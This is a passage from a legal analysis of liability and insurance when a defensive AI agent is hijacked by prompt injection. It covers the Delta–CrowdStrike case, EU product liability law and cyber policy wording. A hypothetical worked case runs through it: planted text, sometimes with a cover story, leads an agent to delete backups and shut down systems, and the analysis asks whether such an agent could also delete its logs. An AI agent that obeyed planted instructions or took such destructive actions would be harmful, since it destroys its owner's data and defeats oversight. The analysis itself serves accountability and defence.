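On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta proceed with the gross negligence claim, citing the allegation about testing on one computer and the CrowdStrike president's public admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong". The bar was low because a court considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. Ellerbe wrote of "indulgent standards", quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* (2025).

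The computer trespass claim also survived, since Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had knowingly changed Delta's computers against Delta's settings. Ellerbe dismissed part of the fraud claim, including everything based on statements made before the parties signed their contract on 30 June 2022. Delta can still argue that CrowdStrike fraudulently promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" (Stempel, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta had withdrawn its claims for product liability and deceptive business practices (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, 2025).

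The ruling was less favourable to Delta on the economic loss rule. Ellerbe rejected Delta's general arguments against the rule, reasoning that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it. The rule determines which claims a customer can bring, while the contract's cap limits what a successful claim is worth. Because the judge left the cap undecided, her decision on the rule does not support the conclusion in Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) that the contract will limit any damages to single-digit millions. Georgia courts have generally refused to let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta could still recover far more than $10m if it proves that claim.

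There is no known ruling on the cap, and one may take some time. In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two companies were still exchanging evidence before trial, in a court division for business cases. They had until autumn 2026 to finish. In that quarter alone, CrowdStrike recorded $18.1m in expenses, net of insurance, for the outage and related matters, which is more than it says it could owe Delta in total.

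The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in July 2025 that Delta was the only customer to have sued CrowdStrike for damages. CrowdStrike says its settlement offers to some other customers are immaterial in amount and entirely covered by its insurance. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Security Management that Delta's negligence claim was unlikely to succeed, and that vendors' liability caps usually leave a winning customer with only a "nominal victory". Delta's gross negligence claim has survived its first test, but Delta could still recover little if it wins.

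### Where a hijacking differs

The manufacturer would find it harder than Delta to prove gross negligence. CrowdStrike's update crashed the computers it reached because of an ordinary programming error, so one test would have revealed the error. A prompt injection may fail hundreds of times and then work. A vendor that ran 720 attack attempts before releasing its agent has shown more than slight care, even if the next attempt destroys a customer's backups. The claim would be stronger if the vendor had done no such testing or had ignored a specific report.

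Causation is also simpler in Delta's case, because CrowdStrike sent the update itself and no criminal intervened. The trespass claim fits a hijacking poorly, since the manufacturer agreed to let the agent act on its systems and the attacker was the trespasser. The parallel would be close if a vendor set an agent to approve its own commands after the owner had turned that feature off. The owner could then complain, as Delta does, that the vendor had overridden the customer's settings.

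Even a promise like the one in Delta's contract might not help the manufacturer. CrowdStrike agreed not to introduce software routines "designed to" give unauthorised outsiders access, or to damage or delete Delta's data. The hijacked agent in the worked case gives an outsider access and deletes data, but the vendor didn't design it to do either. A buyer negotiating a similar promise would want it to cover what an attacker could make the agent do, as well as what the vendor intended.

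The owner's fault could also matter more in a hijacking than in Delta's dispute with CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike has to show that Delta's old systems slowed its recovery, which requires evidence about years of technology spending. The vendor in the worked case only has to produce the settings page where the manufacturer allowed the agent to delete backups.

### Limits in English and German law

Under English law, a court can set aside a liability cap without finding gross negligence. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a clause limiting liability for negligence to be reasonable, and no clause can exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Courts consider the parties' bargaining power and resources, and whether the vendor could have insured against the loss. These protections don't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it.

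Courts reached opposite results in two disputes over liability caps in software contracts. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a council lost about £1.3m because of a software error, and the courts refused to enforce a £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50m of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced a cap of about £100,000 against a £5.5m claim because the parties were experienced businesses with equal bargaining power. That cap was slightly under 2% of the claim, so a manufacturer that had negotiated its contract couldn't defeat a cap just by showing that its loss was far larger.

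German law restricts limits on liability in standard terms much more tightly. No contract can exclude liability for intentional harm in advance, and standard terms can't exclude or limit liability for gross negligence, even between businesses in most cases. If a party breaches a duty essential to the contract through ordinary negligence, standard terms can limit its liability, but not to less than the foreseeable loss typical of such contracts. German courts don't rewrite an invalid clause to save the lawful part, so a cap that made no exception for gross negligence could be entirely invalid. The manufacturer could then claim the full $40m even for ordinary negligence, less a reduction for its own fault. These limits apply only if German law governs the contract, and they are much looser for terms the parties negotiated individually.

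### Claims by outsiders against the owner

The manufacturer also owes $8m to outsiders, who never agreed to the vendor's cap but will often find the manufacturer easier to sue. After the CrowdStrike outage, for example, passengers sued Delta over refunds, and a federal judge let a proposed class action go ahead in May 2025. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that the judge allowed some previously dismissed claims in January 2026.

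A federal court in Texas ruled against airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike directly, holding that federal airline law overrode their state-law claims, according to CrowdStrike (2025). That reasoning does not apply to a manufacturer's customers, so it remains open whether a security vendor owes a duty to the people its customers serve.

Outsiders' claims also depend on the kind of harm. A customer whose delivery arrives late will usually rely on its own contract with the manufacturer, because negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial loss. People whose personal data leaks have a better chance in negligence. In *Bland*, Georgia's Court of Appeals recognised a duty to safeguard personal data, and FMG Law's *Emerging Issues in Data Breach Litigation* says this helps claimants who can allege a foreseeable breach and inadequate security. An owner that let an agent with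 a known weakness read both hostile text and customer records would give claimants evidence on both points.

Data protection law can make these claims easier still. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can claim compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of the rules. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a company that has been hacked must prove its security was appropriate, although the hack alone doesn't prove it was inadequate. The regulation also treats the destruction of data as a breach, so deleting backups could count even if nothing leaked.

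In California, if outsiders steal certain unencrypted data because a company lacked reasonable security, consumers can claim roughly $100 to $800 each without proving what the theft cost them. If the agent had also sent the attacker the records of 10,000 Californians, claims at the highest rate would total about $8m.

The manufacturer might try to blame the agent, but California has restricted that defence. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law applies to both the manufacturer and the owner, but either can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. The manufacturer can therefore still argue that an attacker controlled the agent.

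In California, an owner can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. This makes evidence of an attack more important, because an owner that can't show that an outsider planted the instructions may have no other defence.

### What the agent's logs could prove

Yao would make the agent's log the main evidence in such disputes. A full log records what the user asked for, what the agent read and did, and who approved it. Yao uses this record to classify each harmful step by its relation to the user's request, and then applies an existing legal rule:

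| Type of interaction | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls each step | Ordinary product law decides |
| Collaborative planning, agent acts | The user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it | Often the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained; the user shares fault after knowingly granting blanket authority |
| Collaborative planning, person acts | The agent gives advice and a person follows it | Depends on whether the agent showed its uncertainty and whether the person checked |
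| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | The developer, under strict liability |

In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship was a way to reach the user's goal, even though the user had never approved it. Drift is like an employee's abandoning work for a private errand, for which the employer isn't responsible.

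To classify a step, a court would ask whether a person had set an overall goal and whether the log records a chain of steps from that goal to the harmful act. It would also ask whether the act was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent took a high-risk action, such as an irreversible deletion, without confirmation.

Yao's four cases involve no outside attacker, and the scheme gives strange results when there is one. Suppose the planted text says the backups contain malware and the agent must delete them to protect the company. The log then links the deletion to the manufacturer's goal of securing its systems. Under the scheme, this counts as collaborative planning. The manufacturer may share the fault because it granted the permission, and it may even count as the deployer.

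If the text only orders the agent to delete the backups, nothing in the log connects that order to the manufacturer's goal, so the agent has drifted and the developer is liable for the whole loss. The owner therefore bears more of the loss when the attacker writes a more convincing cover story, although neither the owner nor the developer chose the attacker's words.

The comparison with employees doesn't solve this. An employee whom a fraudster tricks into sending money to the wrong account is still trying to do the job, and the employer usually bears the loss. A hijacked agent is much more like that employee than like one who has gone off on a private errand. A court would do better to ask where the attacker's text entered the log and who could have prevented the agent from acting on it, which are again questions of negligence and shared fault.

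Yao's proposed standard of care for developers works better for hijackings. It would require agents to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain their advice is, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A confirmation step would have asked a person to approve the deletion, but that person might not have stopped it. Testers in Anthropic's study usually missed the planted dangerous command, and Yao acknowledges that users may get used to clicking through confirmations. If the manufacturer's own employee had approved the deletion, the vendor could use the record of that approval against the manufacturer.

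The log may also be missing, because an agent with broad permissions can delete records as easily as backups. Yao would let courts presume that the missing records were unfavorable to the party that controlled the logging. That could be the vendor or the manufacturer, depending on which one stores the logs.

US federal courts don't currently go that far. When a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, a court can presume that the records were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. Poor logging alone wouldn't be enough, so an owner would be wise to keep its own copy of the log where the agent can't reach it.

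### The worked case with and without the cap

The table shows how the $40m loss would be divided under the possible results, before any insurance payment. The shares of fault are invented, and each row assumes that the manufacturer has proved negligence and overcome the economic loss rule. Rows without the cap also assume that the manufacturer has proved gross negligence or found another legal ground for setting the cap aside.

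| Result | Vendor pays | Manufacturer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap upheld, vendor 60% at fault, manufacturer 40% | $0.6m | $39.4m |
| Cap set aside, vendor wholly at fault | $40m | $0 |
| Cap set aside, vendor 60% at fault, manufacturer 40% | $24m | $16m |
| Same shares, but the exclusion of lost income survives | $9.6m | $30.4m |
| Cap set aside, vendor 40% at fault, manufacturer 30%, attacker 30% | $16m | $24m |
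| Cap set aside, manufacturer 50% or more at fault, under Georgia's rule | $0 | $40m |

If the cap applies, shared fault hardly matters, because the vendor owes the same $600,000 whether a court finds it 2% or 100% responsible, unless a rule like Georgia's bars the claim. Without the cap, each percentage point of fault is worth $400,000, so both sides have reason to spend heavily on experts, logs and old emails.

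The manufacturer would then have to collect the money. A judgment for $24m equals 40 years of its fees, and a small vendor might go bankrupt before paying it.

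## What the EU's new product liability law covers

A claimant in negligence must prove that the vendor was careless, but some victims will soon be able to claim under EU law without proving this. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes strict liability, which means the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm the defect causes, even if the maker took all reasonable care. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026.

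The directive gives companies no claim for their own losses, so the manufacturer in the worked case can't use it to recover the $32m of lost income and restoration costs. But a private person harmed by the same hijacking may have a claim against the vendor, and the vendor can't use its liability cap to limit that claim.

### Software as a product

Under the old law, lawyers disputed whether software was a product, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Article 4(1) of the new directive settles the dispute by defining software as a product. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles), this applies whether the customer installs the software or uses it as a cloud service, and a company that provides an AI system is its manufacturer. In the worked case, the agent's manufacturer is the vendor, but the company that bought the agent is also a manufacturer,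 so "maker" is a clearer word for the vendor.

Under Article 4(10), a company also counts as a maker if it puts its own brand on someone else's agent or develops a product for its own use. An owner that builds a defensive agent on a bought model could therefore be strictly liable to outsiders.

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer whose library carried an attacker's hidden instructions would therefore not be liable under the directive. A vendor that built a volunteer's defective library into its agent would be responsible for that defect.

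### Who may claim, and for what

Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. Anyone who takes over an injured person's rights, such as a health insurer that has paid for treatment, can also claim.

Article 6 then limits the kinds of damage that count:

| Damage | What counts | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| To people | Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Distress without a recognised condition |
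| To property | Private property, and property with both private and professional uses | Property used only professionally, and the defective product itself |
| To data | Destruction or corruption of data used only privately | Data with any professional use |

The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. If a defective agent ruined a laptop that someone used for both family and work, the owner could claim for the laptop but not for a spreadsheet on it that served both purposes. The recitals give the risk of too many lawsuits as the reason. They also note that a victim who can restore the data from a backup at no cost has lost nothing, but this reasoning doesn't apply if the agent deletes the backups too.

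The directive does not cover purely financial loss or a personal data leak alone, although data protection law may give the victim of a leak a separate claim. When a defect causes damage that is covered, Article 6(2) also extends compensation to all material losses resulting from that damage. For instance, someone injured by the defect can claim lost wages, but someone who only loses a week's pay because a factory has closed cannot.

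The manufacturer's claim fails on both grounds, since it is a company and it used its systems and backups professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that businesses selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

### Splitting the $8m

Which outsiders could use the directive depends on details that the worked case leaves out. Suppose the manufacturer makes heating systems for homes and offices in the EU and controls them over the internet. When the hijacked agent shuts down the manufacturer's systems in January, the heating also stops and pipes freeze. If each claimant can prove that a defect existed and caused their loss, the $8m owed to outsiders might divide as follows.

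| Outsiders' claim | Amount | Qualifies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers' losses from late deliveries | $4.5m | No | The claimants are companies and the loss is purely financial |
| Burst pipes in shops and offices | $0.8m | No | Property used only professionally |
| Hotel bills of households whose homes were undamaged | $0.5m | No | Purely financial loss |
| Burst pipes in homes | $1.6m | Yes | Private property |
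| Injuries from the cold | $0.4m | Yes | Personal injury |
| Restoring households' deleted heating settings | $0.2m | Probably | Data used privately |
| Total that qualifies | $2.2m | | |
| Total that does not | $5.8m | | |

The vendor could contest the $0.2m for data by showing that the manufacturer also used the settings for its own business, such as planning maintenance. The directive doesn't specify whose use of the data matters.

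The qualifying $2.2m is 5.5% of the $40m loss, but more than three times the vendor's $600,000 cap. If the vendor paid the households the full $2.2m and the manufacturer the full $600,000, the manufacturer would still bear $37.2m before insurance.

The households might also claim from the manufacturer, because its heating systems are products too. The online control service would probably count as part of them, and under the recitals a product can be defective if losing its connection makes it unsafe. If both companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, so a household can collect the full amount from either one.

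How much each company ultimately pays could then depend heavily on which one the households sue. Article 14 lets a company that has paid seek a contribution from the others under national law. But the ban on liability caps protects only the injured person, so the vendor could argue that its contract still limits what the manufacturer can recover from it. A manufacturer that paid the households $2.2m might get back $600,000. If the households sued the vendor instead, the vendor would have to pay them in full and then try to recover a share from the manufacturer.

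### When an agent is defective

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove a defect. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals base this objective test on what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than on what the buyer agreed to.

Two of the vendor's best arguments in a contract dispute are weaker under the directive. A documented warning about prompt injection might mean that a hijacked agent performed as promised, but under the directive a warning can't make an otherwise unsafe product safe. The vendor also can't rely simply on the buyer having given the agent too much access. The directive's safety test covers reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse, and many buyers will predictably give a defensive agent wide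 permissions.

Article 7(2)(i) could also help the households. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a defensive agent seems to fit at least as well. The vendor could reply that it sold the agent to protect a company's computers, not the pipes in other people's homes.

The vendor's strongest argument is that every agent built on a language model can be hijacked, so nobody is entitled to expect one that can't. This argument shouldn't succeed on its own, because the public may be entitled to expect more safety than the industry currently provides. It would be stronger if the vendor had separated the agent's powers and the attack had defeated those protections too.

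### The Cyber Resilience Act

Article 7(2)(f) requires courts to consider cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to safety. For software, the most important source of these will be the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024. It requires makers of digital products to assess security risks, design their products to limit them, ship the products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The Act covers software that customers install and the remote processing it depends on, but generally not a service that runs wholly in the cloud. An agent that runs wholly in the cloud is still a product under the strict liability rules.

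Under Article 10(2)(b), a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A household could argue that prompt injection is a known exploitable vulnerability. The vendor would answer that the Act ties its design requirements to a risk assessment and can't have been meant to ban every product containing a language model. No court has yet decided the point.

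Under the Act as adopted, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The design and update duties apply only from 11 December 2027, and most of them don't cover products already on the market by then unless the maker substantially modifies those products. For an agent that goes on sale between 9 December 2026 and 10 December 2027, a claimant will therefore usually have to prove the defect without relying on those duties. A report that the vendor had to file about an earlier hijacking could still be useful evidence of what the vendor knew.

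The Cyber Resilience Act obliges makers to provide updates. The directive contains no such obligation, but it can make a maker liable for harm that a missing update causes.

### Getting the evidence

A household with burst pipes does not know what happened inside the agent. Article 9 therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court can order the defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document. The claimant must also disclose relevant evidence if the defendant shows that it needs it.

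However, the household may not be able to get the agent's logs, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the manufacturer holds the logs and the household sues only the vendor, Article 9 doesn't help the household get them. Suing both companies would avoid this problem.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 allows a court to presume some of this:

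- **Refusal to disclose:** the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that it must provide.
- **Obvious malfunction:** the court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. An exploding glass bottle is the recitals' example. An agent that deletes the backups it was guarding looks similar, though the vendor would say that it was following instructions, as designed, and that they came from the wrong person.
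- **Typical damage:** the court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. This fits deleted data much better than frozen pipes.
- **Excessive difficulty:** the court presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely.

The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult is probably the most useful one for the households. Under the recitals, a claimant in a case about an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to show this difficulty. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

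Earlier case law may also help claimants. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes *Boston Scientific* (2015), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. Copies of the same agent version share the same code, so a successful attack on one could support a claim about another. The vendor would try to show that the two owners had set their agents up differently.

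### Why control over updates narrows the defences

The maker of an ordinary product can escape liability under Article 11(1)(c) by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Software makers mostly lose this defence, because Article 11(2) removes it when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control, and Article 4(5) defines control to include the ability to supply updates. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) notes that a maker can therefore be liable for a defect that arises only after sale. Almost every vendor of a defensive agent can update it, so a vendor couldn't escape liability by proving that the agent was safe when sold and became unsafe only when attackers invented a new technique.

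The recitals favour the vendor in one respect, because they exclude liability for a missing update if its installation was beyond the maker's control, as when the product's owner never installs an update that the maker supplied. If the manufacturer had left such an update uninstalled for months, the vendor might have a defence even against the households, who had no say in whether it was installed. A vendor that installs its updates automatically couldn't use this defence.

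Article 11(1)(e) provides another defence, known as the development risk defence. The maker isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was within the maker's control. This defence would be strong for a previously unknown kind of attack, but it is weak for prompt injection, which researchers have demonstrated in public for years.

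### The hacker's part and the owner's part

Under Article 13(1) of the directive, an outsider's act does not reduce the maker's liability if that act and a defect together caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a hacker exploiting a security vulnerability. Unlike in Georgia, a household with a $10,000 claim would receive the full amount from the vendor, however much of the blame fell on the attacker.

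The same rule covers the owner's mistakes. A court can reduce compensation only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible, and the manufacturer that owns the agent is neither. Its decision to let the agent delete every backup might greatly reduce what it recovers in its own negligence claim, but wouldn't reduce what the vendor owes the households. The vendor would have to pursue the manufacturer separately for a share. The households must still prove a defect, because a hacker's success doesn't establish one.

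Article 15 prevents any contract or national law from limiting the maker's liability to the injured person. National parliaments can't cap the amount either. The injured person normally has to sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

### Claims against the model provider

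Article 8(1)(b) makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A component can be intangible, or a digital service that the product needs to function. An AI model that runs inside an agent, or that the agent reaches over the internet, seems to count as a component if the vendor authorised the connection. A household could then claim from the model provider, even without a contract between them.

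Under Article 11(1)(f), the model provider isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the product's design rather than to the component it supplied. The defence therefore depends on the cause of prompt injection, which engineers dispute. The AI Now Institute argues that the flaw lies in language models themselves, which would arguably make the model the defective component. If the fault instead lies in letting one process both read hostile text and control critical systems, the defect is in the vendor's design. A court could also find both companies at fault, and the household could then collect from whichever was easier to sue.

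If the maker is outside the EU, Article 8 also makes the product's importer and the maker's authorised representative in the EU possible defendants. A household with a claim against a small American vendor might therefore be able to collect from someone in the EU. If the vendor is bankrupt and nobody else is liable, the directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes.

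Article 12(2) makes a vendor's agreement not to seek reimbursement from a small company that supplied a defective software component binding. The largest model providers are far too big to benefit from this rule.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Many will probably miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany has since finished too. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December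 the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

If a country is late in passing a law to implement the directive, a household there can't sue the vendor under the directive itself, because a directive binds governments, not private companies. The household has to rely on the old national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or possibly claim compensation from the state for the delay.

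The original text also left a one-day gap. The new rules applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026" and the old rules to those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the date to 8 December.

An agent already on the market stays under the old rules at first, but an update that substantially modifies it can bring it under the new ones, because the law then treats it as a new product. A substantial modification must generally change the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also increase or change the risk. An update that lets an agent act without human approval might qualify, but a routine security fix would not.

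National laws are supposed to match the directive closely, but they already differ in ways that could affect a hijacking claim. Finland's draft gives makers no development risk defence, while Germany and most other countries with drafts keep it. Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect or causation, which should make claims easier, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Dropping it may conflict with the directive, which doesn't let countries change the threshold. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents, while Finland's lets them order only how existing evidence is presented and rules out fines for refusing.

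### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, for any kind of damage that national law compensates. It might therefore have been more useful to the manufacturer than the law the EU eventually passed.

Its main rule would have let a court presume that the vendor's breach of a duty of care caused the agent's action, if the manufacturer proved the breach and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the action. The manufacturer would still have had to show that the action caused its loss. For most AI systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

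The proposal would also have let courts order disclosure about "high-risk" AI systems, a category from the EU's AI Act. Defensive agents would often have fallen outside that category, because under the Act's recitals, tools used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. The proposal would have made the manufacturer's negligence claim easier to prove, but it would not have removed the liability cap or made purely financial loss recoverable where national law excluded it.

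The Commission formally withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The official reason was "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*.

### Industry's objections and the replies

Business groups object most to the rules on evidence. According to Faegre Drinker, the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, argues that the tests for presuming a defect are vague and has asked the Commission for guidance. The objection has some merit for AI agents, since nobody knows how courts will define an "obvious malfunction" in software meant to act on its own. The directive allows these presumptions because makers know far more about their products than victims do, and can use that knowledge to rebut them.

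Germany's chambers of commerce are more worried about trade secrets. In a statement that the Bundestag published, they warned that companies' know-how might not be safe without a procedure that lets a judge examine secret evidence in private. Security vendors have another reason for concern, because their records of successful test attacks could help the next attacker. Article 9 limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and requires courts to be able to keep trade secrets confidential, so the protection depends heavily on how well judges use those powers. The chambers also objected to combining easier proof with collective lawsuits and outside funding, though few households would sue a software company alone over a burst pipe.

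The argument over a separate AI liability law has also revived. Before the withdrawal, a Liberal member of the European Parliament called the proposal "profoundly unnecessary", arguing that existing law covered every known case. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, replied that companies already faced 27 different national liability laws. Voss's office also argued that the proposal would impose no new design rules because it applied only after harm occurred.

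The hacking incidents of summer 2026 gave supporters of an AI liability law a new argument. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act in an October debate, Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

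Neither argument addresses the largest part of the loss in the worked case. The AI Act sets duties for companies and fines for breaking them, but it doesn't compensate a company when an outsider hijacks its agent. The phone charger comparison works for the households, whom the new directive already protects, but not for the manufacturer. The manufacturer couldn't use the directive to recover lost production even if a defective charger had burned down its factory.

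## What a cyber policy pays when the agent used its own permissions

The manufacturer is unlikely to recover much of the $40m under the vendor's contract or the EU's new law. Its cyber policy could pay up to $25m, more than 40 times the vendor's liability cap, without the manufacturer having to prove that anyone was careless. But the policy covers only certain events, which most policies describe as security failures or unauthorised use of a computer, and the manufacturer had authorised the agent to use its computers.

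### From the attack to the payment

A policy pays only after a certain kind of event, which insurers call the trigger. What it pays for then depends on which kinds of cover the customer bought. Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Policy* (2019) lets the customer choose among six. The first-party cover pays for lost income, data recovery, extortion and the experts who respond to an attack, so the manufacturer would claim $32m under it. The third-party cover would apply to the $8m owed to outsiders, and it also pays for lawyers to defend the customer against their claims.

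Cover for lost income has a waiting period, which is 12 hours in the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* (2026), a policy form for law firms. Suppose the manufacturer's production stops for ten days and it loses $100,000 an hour, or $1.2m in the first 12 hours. With a 12-hour waiting period, Chubb's form and AIG's *CyberEdge Network Interruption Insurance* (2013) would pay nothing for those hours, but the loss would count towards the $1m retention and use it up, so the manufacturer would bear $1.2m. Once 12 hours have passed, the Oregon form appears to pay for income lost from the start, less the retention, so the manufacturer would bear $1m. If the agent stopped production for only eight hours, none of the three forms would pay for the lost income.

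These details hardly matter for a $40m loss, because it would use up the $25m limit anyway. A sublimit, which is a lower limit on one kind of loss, matters much more. If the policy limited lost income to $5m, the insurer would pay at most $21m instead of $25m.

AIG's 2013 form pays no more than $100,000 for an interruption that results from a security failure in an outside provider's systems. If the agent ran in the vendor's cloud, the insurer could argue that the failure happened there and offer $100,000 for the $24m of lost income. The manufacturer would reply that the agent had shut down machines in its own factory. Chubb's later form lets customers buy cover for interruptions at outside providers. Still, anyone buying a cloud-based agent should check their policy for a similar limit.

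The Chubb and Oregon forms both limit cover for outsiders' claims by excluding physical injury and damage to physical property. In the earlier example, where the manufacturer makes heating systems and the hijacking causes frozen pipes, those exclusions remove $2.4m for burst pipes and $0.4m for injuries. Chubb also excludes most liability that exists only because of a contract, which would probably remove the $4.5m that business customers claim for late deliveries and leave only $0.7m of the $8m covered.

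The manufacturer could still collect the full $25m, because its own losses exceed the limit. But under Chubb's form, the cost of defending outsiders' claims counts towards the limit, and the insurer can stop defending them once it has paid the limit. The manufacturer might then have to defend and pay those claims itself.

Chubb's cover for data recovery pays to rebuild data from written records or matching electronic ones. If the customer can't rebuild the data, it pays only the cost of finding that out, so the insurer may owe less for restoration when the agent destroys the data more completely.

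### Whether anyone gained unauthorised access

An insurer that wanted to refuse the claim would argue that nobody gained unauthorised access. The agent signed in with its own credentials, its permissions allowed every command it gave, and the attacker never logged in. On this reading, the manufacturer lost $40m because its own software made a bad decision.

The manufacturer would argue that the attacker had no permission to do anything on its systems and used the agent as a tool to shut down its machines and delete its backups. A caller who tricks a night guard into unlocking a warehouse doesn't become a permitted visitor because the guard was allowed to hold the key.

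Which reading is stronger depends on the policy's wording. AIG's form covers "a failure or violation of the security of a Computer System", including one that leads to unauthorised access or "unauthorized use". The word "use" helps the manufacturer, since an outsider can arguably use a computer without logging in to it. The form also lists these events only as examples, so another kind of security failure might qualify. But AIG pays only for loss that results "solely" from a security failure, and it could argue that the manufacturer's decision to let the agent delete backups was another cause.

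The Oregon fund's form covers use by an unauthorised person and use "in an unauthorized manner". The manufacturer can argue that it authorised the agent to protect the backups but not to destroy them. The insurer would answer that the settings allowed deletion. That answer seems weak, because permissions record what software can do, and an owner often grants more permissions than it wants the software to use.

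Chubb's wording is the most favourable to the manufacturer. It covers a "malicious or fraudulent" act, and the acts it lists include deleting data and restricting access to a computer. The word "unauthorized" appears only in the item about access and use, so the manufacturer may not have to prove that the deletion was unauthorised. The insurer could argue that the agent had no malice, but the attacker clearly did. Chubb also defines network security as the activities that protect the customer's systems, whether the customer or someone else performs them. Those activities include a defensive agent's work, so a hijacking looks like a failure of network security under that definition.

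All three forms also mention malicious or harmful code. In the AI Now Institute's demonstration, the agent ran the attacker's program, which easily fits that wording. The agent in the worked case used only ordinary commands to shut down machines and delete files, so the manufacturer would have to make the harder argument that a paragraph of plain English counts as code when a language model reads it.

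American courts usually resolve a real ambiguity against the insurer that drafted the policy. The manufacturer therefore usually needs only a reasonable reading, even if it isn't the best one, and these three forms allow one. The insurer would argue that the wording isn't ambiguous, and some court decisions would support it.

### Court cases about deceived people and systems

No known court ruling addresses a cyber insurance claim for a hijacked agent. The closest American cases concern criminals who tricked a company's staff or software into paying out money. Most involved crime insurance, which covers theft rather than lost production, so the policies are worded differently from cyber policies.

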